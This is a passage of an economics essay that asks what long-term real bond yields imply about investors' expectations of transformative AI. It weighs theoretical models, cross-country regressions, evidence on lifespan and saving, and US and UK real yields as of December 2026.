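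There is good evidence that the rich do save more. According to Harvard Magazine (2022), top earners in the United States have saving rates 10 to 20 percentage points higher than the bottom 90% of people born in the same years. Research summarised in *What explains the decline in r\*?* finds that rising income inequality since the 1980s lowered the natural rate of interest more than the ageing of the baby boomers did.

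But the formula describes the economy after the boom. While capitalists' consumption is growing, each percentage point of that growth adds a percentage point to the interest rate, as in the Ramsey rule with σ = 1. Caballero's model also has two possible long-run outcomes, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. The economy starts near the first and stays there if investors price AI sensibly. It reaches the second only if investors overestimate the returns on AI for a while, and the interest rate rises during the resulting building boom. If they correct their estimates too early, the economy returns to where it started without reaching the lower rate.

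The January 2026 abstract of Caballero's paper mentioned only that growing wealth lowers the return investors require. The July version gives equal prominence to the rise in rates during the boom. Andrews and Farboodi cite Caballero's model as a possible reason for falling yields, but its current form predicts high rates first and low rates later. A thirty-year yield averages the two periods, so it could rise or fall depending on how long the boom lasts. A fall would be easier to detect in forward rates for distant years.

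Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, start from the same difference in spending habits but look at the shorter term. When AI moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners, who don't, total demand may fall and the economy may slump. Central banks can then turn the slump into a boom by loosening policy. This is a reason to expect low interest rates early on, if the drop in workers' spending outweighs what firms spend on building.

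### Safer government debt

In the models so far, Treasuries are perfectly safe. If investors have some doubt about American public finances, Treasury yields include a premium for that risk, and good news about growth could reduce the premium. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that Treasury holders are in effect betting on productivity.

The government's future surpluses, meaning taxes minus all spending except interest, ultimately support its debt. Faster growth increases tax revenue a lot and spending only a little. Kung, Lustig and Paron use rules of thumb from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress. By these rules, if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Spending on Medicare and Medicaid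 depends mostly on how many people are old. Social Security pensions follow prices once a person has retired, so they catch up with higher wages only as new people retire.

On this basis, an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of existing debt, now about $32 trillion. An extra half point would add $6.5 trillion, and debt would level off at around 124% of GDP instead of reaching 172% by 2055, as the CBO expects. The effect on yields is less clear, because the article gives two figures for how far nominal yields would fall if investors fully priced in the extra 0.1 points: about 70 basis points in one place and 101 in another. About two fifths of the larger figure comes from lower expected inflation, which would lower the yields on ordinary Treasuries but not on TIPS.

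Kung, Lustig and Paron include the Ramsey effect in these calculations. Real interest rates rise with growth, roughly one for one in the long run, which halves the gain in the value of the debt. They claim that when growth rises by a tenth or half of a percentage point, better public finances outweigh the higher safe rate. This could hardly hold if growth reached 30%. Compensation for fiscal risk can't fall below zero, so good news can at most remove the compensation already in the yield, while the safe rate would rise by tens of percentage points.

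Even with modest growth, this mechanism lowers yields only if Congress neither spends the extra revenue nor cuts taxes. Kung, Lustig and Paron cite the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. The CBO's rules also apply to ordinary productivity growth, in which wages rise too. If AI moved income from wages to profits and the government taxed profits more lightly than wages, revenue could grow more slowly than the economy. The fiscal explanation is therefore hard to combine with Maresca's, in which workers lose their incomes, although both predict lower yields.

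### A race to own AI

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, found that interest rates could rise sharply. This model came a year before the one in which rates fall to zero. In it, AI takes over all human work on the day it arrives, and growth jumps to 30% a year. Each household then receives a share of the AI workforce that depends on how much capital it owns that day. In the baseline case, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so a household can get a larger share only if others get less.

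Maresca runs the model with two sets of beliefs about when AI will arrive, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and the other on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In the version without the race, households share the AI labour equally, regardless of their wealth.

| Beliefs about arrival | Race for AI labour | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | 3.05% | 7.21% |
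| Cotra | Yes | 9.85% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | No | 3.07% | 5.66% |
| Metaculus | Yes | 16.34% | 12.47% |

Households in this model save heavily, which would normally lower interest rates. Here they put their savings into capital, because a bond gives its owner no claim on AI labour. Everyone would like to borrow to buy capital, and nobody wants to lend unless the interest makes up for the claim on AI labour they give up. The ordinary return on capital falls as capital accumulates, and the interest rate stays far above it. Since the households are identical, they all save the same amount and none gains a larger claim on AI labour than the others.

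At the start of the race they save about 80% of the economy's output. Maresca calls this extreme and expects real-world frictions to moderate it, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the 10 to 16% figure.

Whether interest rates rise or fall depends on the rule that only capital counts. If some of the AI workforce went to people with political influence, for example, a fortune in Treasuries might serve as well as a fortune in stocks. Bonds would then not have to pay more than capital, and the race would lower interest rates because the extra saving reduces the return on capital. A bondholder might also plan to sell her bonds and buy AI companies just before the day arrives, but she doesn't know when that will be, and the companies may cost far more by then.

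In both of Maresca's models, people save because they expect their labour to lose its value. Rates rise in the first model, where everyone can buy capital, and fall in the second, where many people can buy only safe bonds. Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Data on where people with this worry actually put their savings would help show which model is closer to the truth.

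### Firms that need to borrow

Companies that want to build data centres need other people's savings. If they expect AI to make a new data centre very profitable, they will offer higher interest rates, and governments and home buyers will have to match them or borrow less. Rates rise until the least promising projects no longer look worthwhile. Unlike the Ramsey effect, this mechanism doesn't require anyone to feel richer or save less.

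Technology companies had already raised $250 billion of debt worldwide by early June, according to a Morgan Stanley estimate cited in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026). Analysts told Reuters that this borrowing, along with inflation and changing expectations of the Federal Reserve, helped push thirty-year Treasury yields in May to their highest level since 2007. However, Horwich (2026) writes in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, an article for the Minneapolis Fed, that weaker investment in housing is offsetting the pressure from data centres for now.

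Good news about technology can lead firms to delay investment. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by the economist Raj Chetty on investments that firms can't undo. A company that expects much better chips in two years may wait for them, and if many companies wait, demand for funds and interest rates both fall. AI firms' spending so far suggests that they would rather build now.

Several economists expect AI investment to push rates up first, and other forces to lower them later, if at all. In a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, a central banker suggested that AI investment may have raised the neutral (or natural) rate, but said this could reverse once the productivity gains arrive, or if more income goes to well-off people. Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, predicts that a true AI boom would raise real rates "for a considerable period of time".

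Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, distinguishes surprise productivity booms from expected ones, according to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026). A surprise boom gives the Federal Reserve room to lower rates, because output grows before spending does. If everyone already expects the boom, they may spend the gains before they exist, and the Fed should be readier to raise rates. This advice concerns the short-term rates that a central bank sets, but the second case has the same logic as the harvest economy, where people try to eat next year's grain.

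Investment demand can raise real yields even if nobody expects growth of 30% or extinction, because a firm will invest if it expects a good profit on its next data centre. High yields would therefore not prove that investors believe in transformative AI and, because of the other mechanisms, low yields don't prove that they reject it.

| Mechanism | Effect on long-term real rates | What the effect depends on |
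|---|---|---|
| Uncertain growth | Down | AI might leave people poorer than they would have been without it |
| New goods | Flat if variety grows as fast as spending, otherwise up | How much people can spend on goods that don't exist yet |
| Relative position | Flat in one extreme case, otherwise up | People care only about the gap in dollars between themselves and others |
| Workers who save in bonds | Down | Workers avoid shares, and shareholders can't borrow freely from them |
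| Owners who save more | Up during the boom, down afterwards | The boom lasts long enough, and owners keep saving more as they get richer |
| Safer government debt | Down, for Treasuries only | Growth rises modestly, and Congress keeps the extra revenue |
| Race to own AI | Up | Capital gives a claim on AI labour and bonds do not |
| Firms that need to borrow | Up | Firms build now instead of waiting, and other borrowers don't cut back as much |

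## Cross-country and survey evidence on growth, mortality risk and saving

Since the models disagree, it helps to check whether real rates have been higher when people expected faster growth. Chow and colleagues tested this in their November 2023 paper, using bonds from dozens of countries. For the extinction half of the argument, they relied on other researchers' studies of whether people save less when they expect to die sooner.

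### Measuring real rates in many countries

The cleanest data come from inflation-linked bonds, which many governments now sell. Chow and colleagues used yields from fourteen countries, including Britain (from 1985), Brazil, Israel and Japan. For a larger sample, they took ten-year nominal yields in 89 countries and subtracted the inflation that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years. The inflation and growth forecasts both come from Consensus Economics, which surveyed forecasters twice a year until 2014 and has surveyed them quarterly since.

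Most earlier researchers had no such surveys and estimated expected inflation from past inflation, usually with a formula that predicts the next period's rate from the last one. Chow and colleagues object that investors look ahead. In September 2023, American inflation over the previous year was 3.7% and falling fast, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Anyone who used 3.7% as the forecast would have put the real interest rate a full percentage point too low. (Such formulas normally predict some return to the average, so the typical error is probably smaller.)

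Yields also have to be adjusted for default risk, because a government that might not repay has to offer a higher yield whatever its growth prospects. Chow and colleagues had prices for 62 countries' credit default swaps, which are contracts that insure lenders against default. They used these prices to calculate a yearly probability of default, assuming that lenders would recover 60% of their money, and subtracted that probability from the yield.

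This seems to subtract too much. If insurance costs 1% a year, the implied probability of default is about 2.5% a year, but a lender who would lose only 40% in a default needs just one extra percentage point of interest to break even. The error could create a false link with growth. In a debt crisis, growth forecasts fall and insurance gets more expensive, so too large a deduction makes the safe rate appear to fall too. Chow and colleagues report that the link stays positive and significant if they subtract the cost of insurance instead, so its sign doesn't depend on which deduction they use, though its size might.

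### What the regressions found

With these data, they fitted straight lines of the form

real rate = α + β × expected growth

Here β is how many percentage points higher the real rate is when expected growth is one point higher. Under the Ramsey rule, β equals 1/σ, so it should be 1 if σ is 1. They fitted the line both to the levels of the two variables and to their changes over various periods. The table gives β and, in brackets, R², the share of the variation in real rates that the line accounts for.

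| What the line compares | Inflation-linked bonds, GDP growth | Inflation-linked bonds, consumption growth | Nominal bonds, GDP growth | Nominal bonds, consumption growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.60 (0.21) | 0.65 (0.27) | 0.19 (0.01) | 0.19 (0.01) |
| Changes between surveys | 0.99 (0.06) | 0.50 (0.02) | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.23 (0.01) |
| Changes over two years | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.44 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.01) | 0.28 (0.02) |
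| Changes over five years | 0.40 (0.03) | 0.63 (0.10) | 0.89 (0.04) | 0.82 (0.08) |

All sixteen coefficients are positive, and all but one are statistically significant at the 5% level. Chow and colleagues trust the changes more than the levels, because a constant error in a country's default adjustment cancels out of the changes. The twelve coefficients on changes average 0.53, which means that when forecasters expected one more point of growth, the real rate typically rose by about half a point. This corresponds to a σ of nearly 2.

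Expected growth accounts for very little of the movement in rates, though. In the regressions on changes, R² never exceeds 0.10. Christensen and Rudebusch list other forces that economists blame for the long fall in real rates before 2020, including ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and large inflows of precautionary savings from emerging economies. Rachel (2025) estimates that shifts in the supply of and demand for capital lowered the natural rate by about five percentage points. With a coefficient of 0.53, expected growth would have had to fall by more than nine points to lower the rate that much.

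### Whether growth is the cause

A positive coefficient doesn't prove that growth expectations move interest rates, because something else could move both. An ageing population, for example, could lower growth forecasts and real rates across the rich world, since it means fewer workers and more people with savings. The regressions use a single constant for all countries and years, so they can't separate a shared decline like this from the Ramsey effect. The 183 observations of five-year changes in inflation-linked yields are also less informative than their number suggests, because the periods overlap. Two that start six months apart have four and a half years in common.

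Other problems make the coefficient too small. Forecasters' opinions measure investors' beliefs imperfectly, and this measurement error pulls β towards zero. Capital also crosses borders. If only Chileans expect to be richer, they can borrow abroad, and Chile's interest rate need not rise much. Transformative AI would presumably raise growth in many countries at once, leaving fewer foreigners willing to lend, so its effect on rates could be larger than these country-by-country comparisons suggest.

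Chow and colleagues planned to use patents to test whether higher expected growth causes higher real rates. News of valuable patents should raise expected growth without otherwise changing how much people want to save, so if real rates rise after such news, growth is the likely reason. They wrote the introduction to their November 2023 paper as if they had this result, though the patent section contains only one sentence announcing it and the words "In progress." They still claimed causation in the December 2024 revision, but Andrews and Farboodi describe the cross-country results in the June 2026 version as correlations and mention no patent test.

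### Whether the growth arrived

If investors predict growth well, high real rates should be followed by fast growth. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues plotted real yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against economic growth over the next ten, fifteen and twenty years. Higher yields tended to be followed by faster growth at each horizon. Based on a line fitted to these data, the American ten-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022 implies annual growth of 2.6% over the following decade. Britain's rate of −0.2% implies 0.7%.

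They rightly warned that this takes the data "far too seriously". The twenty-year chart pairs each yield with the following twenty years of growth, so with data up to 2022 it can include only four American starting points, at the ends of 1999 to 2002. The first and last share seventeen of their twenty years of growth, so they are close to a single observation.

To get a longer record, Chow and colleagues also compared nominal interest rates with nominal GDP growth in 39 countries, going back as far as 1954. The relationship is again positive, but inflation raises both, so it would be positive even if real rates were unrelated to real growth. They call this evidence significantly weaker.

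### Studies that find a weak or negative link

Andrews and Farboodi cite several earlier studies that instead found a modest or negative relationship between growth and real rates, including work by Claudio Borio and co-authors (2017), Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West (2019), and Kenneth Rogoff, Barbara Rossi and Paul Schmelzing (2024). They point out that these studies used shorter-term interest rates, other measures of expected inflation, or both.

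The business cycle can make short-term rates negatively correlated with growth even if the long-run relationship is positive. Poor estimates of expected inflation mostly make a true relationship harder to detect, but they can also make it appear reversed. For example, if inflation drops quickly while growth prospects improve, a formula that uses past inflation will overestimate expected inflation and so underestimate the real rate.

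It is unclear how much of the disagreement this explains, because Chow and colleagues did not rerun the older regressions with their own measures. Long-term rates may also depend on central banks more than Chow and colleagues assume. In Nagel's model (*Leaning Against Inflation Experiences*, 2026), people base their long-run inflation expectations on the inflation they have lived through, and don't foresee that inflation and short-term real rates will later reverse. Long-term real rates then move about as much as short-term ones, so choosing a ten-year bond would not remove the influence of monetary policy.

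Maturity can't explain the findings of Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing, who studied long-maturity rates from 1311 to 2022. According to Obstfeld's *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates* (2023), they found that real rates fell by an average of 1.6 basis points a year, or about eleven percentage points over the seven centuries. The decline continued even after the industrial revolution raised growth per person from almost nothing to between 1% and 2% a year, which fits poorly with the Ramsey rule's prediction that faster growth raises real rates.

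Chow and colleagues reply that much of the decline probably reflects falling default risk. In Schmelzing's earlier estimates, real rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt that governments would repay. People may also have become more patient over the centuries. With a coefficient of 0.53, an extra 1.5 points of growth would have raised the real rate by about 0.8 points, and a downward trend of 1.6 basis points a year would cancel that in fifty years. A real growth effect could therefore be undetectable in the long record, but the record provides no positive evidence for one.

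### From half a point to thirty per cent

A rise in growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate by about 15 percentage points at the average coefficient, more than the whole decline since 1311. The smallest and largest of the twelve coefficients give increases of 6 and 28 points.

These figures extrapolate far beyond the data. To limit the influence of outliers, Chow and colleagues dropped every case in which a growth forecast changed by more than half a point between consecutive surveys, so a change of 28 points is at least 56 times the largest in their main sample. (The estimates kept the same signs, and mostly the same significance, when the outliers were included.) A line fitted to small changes in ordinary growth can't show whether new goods, fear of ruin or concentrated ownership would weaken the relationship during an AI boom. The regressions are reasonable evidence that the effect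 is positive for changes of a few points or less, but estimating its size at 30% growth still requires theory.

Even a moderate rise in expected growth would be hard to detect in real interest rates. If investors came to expect 5% growth instead of 2%, the average coefficient implies that the real rate would rise by 1.6 percentage points. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said long-term rates had risen roughly 3.5 points since the depths of the pandemic, which he thought was probably due to the fight against inflation.

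### Do people who expect to die sooner save less?

There is far less evidence about extinction. Chow and colleagues searched for research on how real rates respond to existential risk when they wrote the forum post, and found essentially none, partly because nobody has a reliable record of how that risk has changed. Researchers have instead studied an earlier step in the argument, whether individuals save less when they expect shorter lives.

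The study that best isolates the effect of expected lifespan took place in Malawi, where many people underestimated how long they were likely to live. Chow and colleagues report that Ciancio and co-authors (2020) gave people information that corrected this, and those who came to expect longer lives invested more in crops and livestock. The information changed their beliefs but not their health, so longer expected lifespan is the natural explanation for the extra investment.

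Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied a new AIDS treatment that reached some parts of Malawi earlier than others. The treatment raised life expectancy considerably, and people saved more and spent more on education as a result. But it also allows sick people to work and frees their relatives from caring for them, so some of the extra saving may have come from higher incomes.

Two other studies concern education, which, like saving, means giving something up now for a later benefit. Huntington's disease is an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to around 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) found that people who learn early that they carry the gene are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that each additional year of life expectancy increased years of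 schooling by 3%. Both results fit the theory, but neither is about lending. Someone who leaves college because of a diagnosis may start earning sooner, and could even have more savings for a while. Carriers of the Huntington's gene also expect years of illness during their working lives, so a degree is less valuable to them whatever their attitude to saving.

Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found that people in the United States who are pessimistic about their own survival save less, even after controlling for risk attitudes, cognitive ability and social position. This is a correlation, and poor health could cause both the pessimism and the low saving.

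These studies make it likely that expected lifespan affects saving. They don't measure an effect on interest rates, since one person's saving is too small to move the market. The risk of extinction might affect saving more than the risk of an individual's death, since extinction leaves no heirs to save for. It might also affect saving less, because a doctor's diagnosis is concrete and personal, while people may not rearrange their finances over a danger they find abstract, even if they tell a survey that it is likely.

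### Saving during the Cold War

Nuclear war is a closer parallel, since it threatened whole populations at once, but Chow and colleagues contradict themselves about its effect on saving. They wrote in the forum post that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict saved less, but in November 2023 they wrote that such people had a higher savings rate, citing a 1990 survey of 431 Americans by Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod.

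The forum post appears to have the direction of the relationship right. Russett and Slemrod titled their 1993 article on the survey *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, so less fear went with more saving. Slemrod's comparison of nineteen rich countries in the 1980s points the same way. Even according to the November 2023 account, countries whose people were more afraid of nuclear war saved less.

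The confusion may come from the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* uses to show how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe. Slemrod and others compared the clock with the American savings rate during the Cold War, and Chow and colleagues report a positive correlation. But more minutes to midnight means less danger, so if the correlation is with the number of minutes, Americans saved more when the danger seemed lower.

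None of this is strong evidence. Nineteen countries is a small sample, and countries with different fears also have different pensions and taxes. Many things besides the nuclear threat changed how much Americans saved during the Cold War. Unlike extinction, nuclear war might leave many survivors in poverty, which is a reason to save more. If frightened people still saved less, their wish to spend while they could must have outweighed their wish to prepare for the aftermath.

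## What current long-term real yields imply

On December 2, 2026, investors could lend to the US government for thirty years at 3.28% a year above inflation. That is about twice the 1.6% that Chow and colleagues considered low at the start of 2023. The thirty-year yield was then well below the 2.8% that their model gives for a world without AI, and it is now about half a percentage point above it.

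### Yields then and now

The latest yields in the table are from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The older yields are from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* and the matching ten-year and twenty-year series in FRED, the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The older yields are monthly averages, except in the twenty-year row, where they are annual averages.

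| TIPS maturity | Lowest before 2020 | Lowest since | January 2023 | December 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | −0.77% (November 2012) | −1.07% (August 2021) | 1.29% | 2.91% |
| Twenty years | 0.22% (2012) | −0.43% (2021) | 1.73% (all of 2023) | 3.14% |
| Thirty years | 0.33% (December 2012) | −0.44% (November 2021) | 1.42% | 3.28% |

The thirty-year yield was still only 1.60% in May 2023. Current yields look high compared with those of the 2010s, but less so compared with those of earlier years. Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.69% in June 2007, when few bond investors were probably thinking about AI.

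Real yields on British index-linked gilts, the equivalent of TIPS, have risen too. The ten-year real yield was about −0.2% at the end of 2022. In August 2026 the government sold a gilt maturing in 2035 at a real yield of 1.725%, according to Newsquawk's *The UK sells GBP 1.5bln 1.125% 2035 I/L Gilt*. On September 3 it sold one maturing in 2049 at 2.496%, according to Newsquawk's *UK DMO sells GBP 900mln 1.875%*. It had sold the same gilt at 2.019% in March, according to the UK Debt Management Office's *Result of the Sale by Auction of £500 Million of 1⅞% Index-linked* (2026).

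British real yields were well below zero before they reached their current levels. Investment Week's *Investors pile into inflation-linked gilts at auction* describes the sale of a gilt due in 2024 at −1.26%, when real yields were the lowest since Britain first offered inflation-linked bonds in the early 1980s. Yields then fell further, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a fifty-year gilt at −2.4%. Buyers who hold it to maturity will get back less than a third of the purchasing power they paid. That price is hard to explain by how rich people expected to be in 2071. Pension funds that have promised inflation-linked pensions need matching assets, and Newsquawk credits them with much of the steady demand for these gilts. When such buyers set the price, the yield can be a poor guide to expectations of economic growth.

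### Cotra's probabilities in the standard model

Chow and colleagues took existing AI forecasts and asked what yields would be if investors believed them, rather than inferring a probability from yields.

Their main case uses a smoothed version of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 estimates, with a 2% chance of transformative AI each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. It assumes a 15% chance that everyone dies if transformative AI arrives, a figure taken from the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker that closed in 2022. If humanity survives, growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year and stays there. With σ = 1 and ρ = 1%, the model predicts a thirty-year real yield of 5.9%, about three percentage points higher than without transformative AI.

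They then varied the timelines:

| What investors believe about transformative AI | Percentage points added to the thirty-year yield |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 (Cotra) | 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032, same yearly chance afterwards | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027, same yearly chance afterwards | 13.0 |

Based on the last two rows, they wrote that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI arriving within ten years, meaning that investors gave it a very low probability. Adding 6.5 points to the yield at the time would have made it about 8%, and no real yield in their data had ever exceeded 5%. They also checked whether fear of a slump could be hiding the effect. With a 20% chance that growth stops for good by 2053, which they thought unrealistically high, Cotra's timelines still added 2.1 points.

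The evidence against the top two rows is weaker. The thirty-year yield rose by two points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%, which Chow and colleagues sensibly attributed to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. But if yields can move two points in a year for reasons unrelated to AI, the 2023 yield could have included an AI effect of half a point or even a full point without anyone being able to tell. The exercise was therefore strong evidence against very short timelines but weak evidence against a one-in-five chance of transformative AI by 2043.

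Moving the calculation's starting point to the end of 2026, and extending the 4% yearly chance to 2056, raises the maximum contribution of Cotra's timelines to about 3.6 percentage points. The model would then predict a yield of up to 6.4%, almost double the actual yield. So although yields have doubled, investors still don't seem to hold the view Cotra held in 2022, or they don't expect AI to have the effects the model assumes.

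### From yields back to probabilities

The inference can also run the other way. The numbers below are original arithmetic, not a result from any of the papers. Let x be the part of today's yield that is there only because investors think AI may bring abundance or extinction. Turning the earlier formula around gives the probability that one or the other arrives by year T:

P ≈ 1 − e^(−xT)

If x is one percentage point on the thirty-year yield, investors see about a 26% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. If x is one point on the ten-year yield, they see only about a 10% chance within ten years.

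Nobody can observe x, because it is today's yield minus what the yield would be if nobody expected anything from AI, and that baseline has to be a guess. The table uses three baselines. The first is the 2.8% from the model. The second is the yield in January 2023, on the assumption that AI contributed nothing to yields then and that AI alone has moved them since. The third applies the same assumption to the lows of 2012.

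| Yield without AI | Implied chance by 2036 (ten-year bond) | By 2046 (twenty-year bond) | By 2056 (thirty-year bond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% at every maturity | 1–2% | 7–8% | 13–15% |
| As in January 2023 | 15–22% | 25–29% | 43–47% |
| As at the lows of 2012 | 31–43% | 44–51% | 59–64% |

(The twenty-year column uses the annual averages for 2023 and 2012.)

The lower number in each cell comes directly from the formula and applies if the danger is extinction. The higher number assumes that growth jumps from 1% to 30%, with the same chance of this happening each year. A boom would lower a bond's price less than extinction would, so for the same yield, investors must think a boom is more likely.

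The thirty-year bond's real yield implies a probability of transformative AI between 13% and 64%. Almost all of that range comes from the choice of baseline, meaning the real yield expected without transformative AI. If the baseline were above 3.28%, none of the yield could be attributed to AI. A single "market-implied" probability therefore mostly reflects an assumption about the baseline.

Whichever baseline is used, current yields are very hard to reconcile with a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 but quite easily fit a 10% chance. A 50% chance would add 4.5 to 6.9 percentage points to the ten-year yield, so the yield without AI would have to be −1.6% or lower. The monthly average has not been that low since FRED's series began in 2003, not even in 2021. A 10% chance would add only about 0.7 to 1.1 points, which implies a yield of around 2% without AI, about what ten-year TIPS paid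 for much of the period from 2003 to 2007.

The calculation also assumes that x is the whole effect of AI on yields. If the prospect of AI makes workers save more in safe bonds, or makes government debt look safer, that lowers yields, so the same yield would imply a higher probability.

### Why yields have risen since 2021

Much of the rise came too early for AI to be a natural explanation. According to FRED, the thirty-year yield rose from −0.44% in November 2021 to 1.60% in November 2022. That is more than half of the increase to date, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on the last day of that period. The yield reached 2.48% in October 2023. In May 2026, after two and a half years of very fast progress in AI, it was only a quarter of a point higher, at 2.73%. It has risen by roughly another half point since.

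#### Central banks and the supply of bonds

The table leaves out the 2021 lows in real yields. They are a poor baseline because the Federal Reserve was holding short-term rates near zero and buying Treasuries in huge quantities at the time. It stopped adding to its holdings in March 2022, the month it began raising rates, and later let them shrink.

In *How elastic is the gilt market?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Turko and Preston (2026) estimate that sales equal to 1% of all gilts raise the ten-year yield by around 3.2 basis points. Britain's ten-year real yield rose by about 1.9 percentage points between the end of 2022 and August 2026. By their estimate, producing the whole rise would take sales of about 60% of the market. This stretches the estimate well beyond its intended use, but it suggests that the end of central-bank buying explains only part of the rise in real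 yields, at least in Britain. The effect is larger in the United States, according to American estimates that Turko and Preston cite. They also find that gilt investors have become about two thirds less responsive to price over the past few decades, so each sale now moves yields more than it used to.

Government borrowing affects yields in the same way, because investors have to be persuaded to hold the new bonds. If they expect US government debt to keep growing, as the Congressional Budget Office does, they may want a higher yield both for holding more of it and for the risk that the government won't manage it well.

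#### Inflation, without much expected inflation

News reports mostly attribute the latest rise to inflation. The nominal thirty-year yield rose from 4.63% on February 27, 2026 to 5.66% on October 5, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, attributes months of rising yields to a stronger economy than investors had expected, uncomfortably high inflation and heavy borrowing for data centres. In September, business surveys that JPMorgan's economists thought consistent with 5% annual growth set off a wave of selling. National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) cites fears that geopolitical turmoil will keep causing supply shocks.

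Yet investors aren't asking for much compensation for long-run inflation. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year Treasury yields since February was in the yield on inflation-linked Treasuries (TIPS). On December 2 the ordinary ten-year Treasury yielded 5.07% and the inflation-linked one 2.91%, a gap of 2.2 points. The most likely way to reconcile this with the news reports is that investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep inflation down by raising real short-term rates. Traders seem to expect increases, since one-year Treasuries yield 4.72% and the overnight rate is 3.89%.

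That can explain a good deal of the rise in ten-year yields from 2.18% in June to 2.78% in October, according to FRED. It explains less of the rise in thirty-year yields, because if the central bank held real short rates two points higher for five years and then brought them back down, the thirty-year yield would rise by only a third of a point.

Treating the published yields as zero-coupon yields, the forward rate for years 20 to 30 averaged about 0.3% in 2021 and 1.9% in 2023, and was 3.6% on December 2, 2026. Federal Reserve policy next year should hardly affect a rate for the 2040s and 2050s, unless investors mistake a temporary squeeze for a lasting one, as the people in Nagel's model do. So there has also been a longer-lasting change in the natural rate, the term premium, or both.

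#### The term premium and the demand for capital

A higher term premium is a plausible explanation for the rise in long-term real yields. Inflation and supply shocks have made long bonds riskier to hold than they seemed in 2021, and the Federal Reserve is no longer buying them in large amounts. However, estimates of the premium's size depend on the statistical model used.

The natural rate may also have risen. Rachel estimates that shifts in the supply of and demand for capital had lowered it by about five percentage points. Reversing a little over a third of that decline would account for the entire rise in the thirty-year yield since January 2023, even if AI had no effect.

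Companies will borrow to build data centres without expecting anything like 30% growth, which makes the rise in real yields harder to interpret. Phillips describes these companies as competing with the Treasury for investors' money. Any part of the rise that comes from this borrowing belongs in the baseline, not in x.

The prospect of worldwide abundance or extinction should affect real yields in Britain and the United States by about the same amount. But from the end of 2022 to August 2026, the ten-year real yield rose by about 1.9 percentage points in Britain and only 0.8 in the United States. A few tenths of the British increase may come from a planned change to the price index that gilts follow. Most of the difference must still have local causes, and local causes can be large in the United States too.

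This evidence suggests that the second and third rows of the probability table are too high. AI probably accounts for a modest share of the rise in yields, if any. But even a modest share would imply that investors see a non-trivial chance of transformative AI. If half a percentage point of today's thirty-year yield came from the prospect of abundance or extinction, investors would be assigning about a 14% chance to one or the other by 2056, and none of the evidence above could rule that out.

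### What forecasters and Silicon Valley expect

Cotra's 2022 median date for transformative AI, 2040, is about fourteen years away. A 50% chance of transformative AI by then would add 3.7 to 5 percentage points to a fourteen-year yield, more than the roughly 3% that such a bond pays in total.

A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 gave later dates. The institute's report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction). Suppose for now that this means even odds of transformative AI by 2050. That would add about 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points to the yield on a bond maturing then. The actual yield is about 3.2%, so without AI it would have to be between 0.3% and 0.7%, close to the lows of 2012. That's possible but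 not very plausible, given everything else that has pushed yields up.

The panel forecast a different milestone, though, which is AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its dates assume that this happens before 2100. Someone could expect such AI by 2050 and still expect growth far below 30%. The panel's dates conflict with current yields only if such AI would transform the economy almost at once.

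Many people in San Francisco think something like that and, as Halperin noted, are betting heavily on it. The size of the bond market helps explain why those bets don't show up in interest rates. If these believers sold $50 billion of Treasuries to fund their bets, they would be selling about 0.16% of the $32 trillion market. By Turko and Preston's estimate for gilts, that would move the ten-year yield by half a basis point. Even an effect several times larger would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily changes in the yield.

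Long-term yields may already reflect a milder version of San Francisco's view. Based on the cross-country regressions, growth of 5% instead of 2% would raise real yields by about 1.6 percentage points, and the thirty-year yield has risen by 1.9 points since January 2023. But the level of yields alone can't show whether the cause is an expectation of faster growth, a larger term premium, or a greater supply of government debt.

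## Bond yields around the release of new AI models

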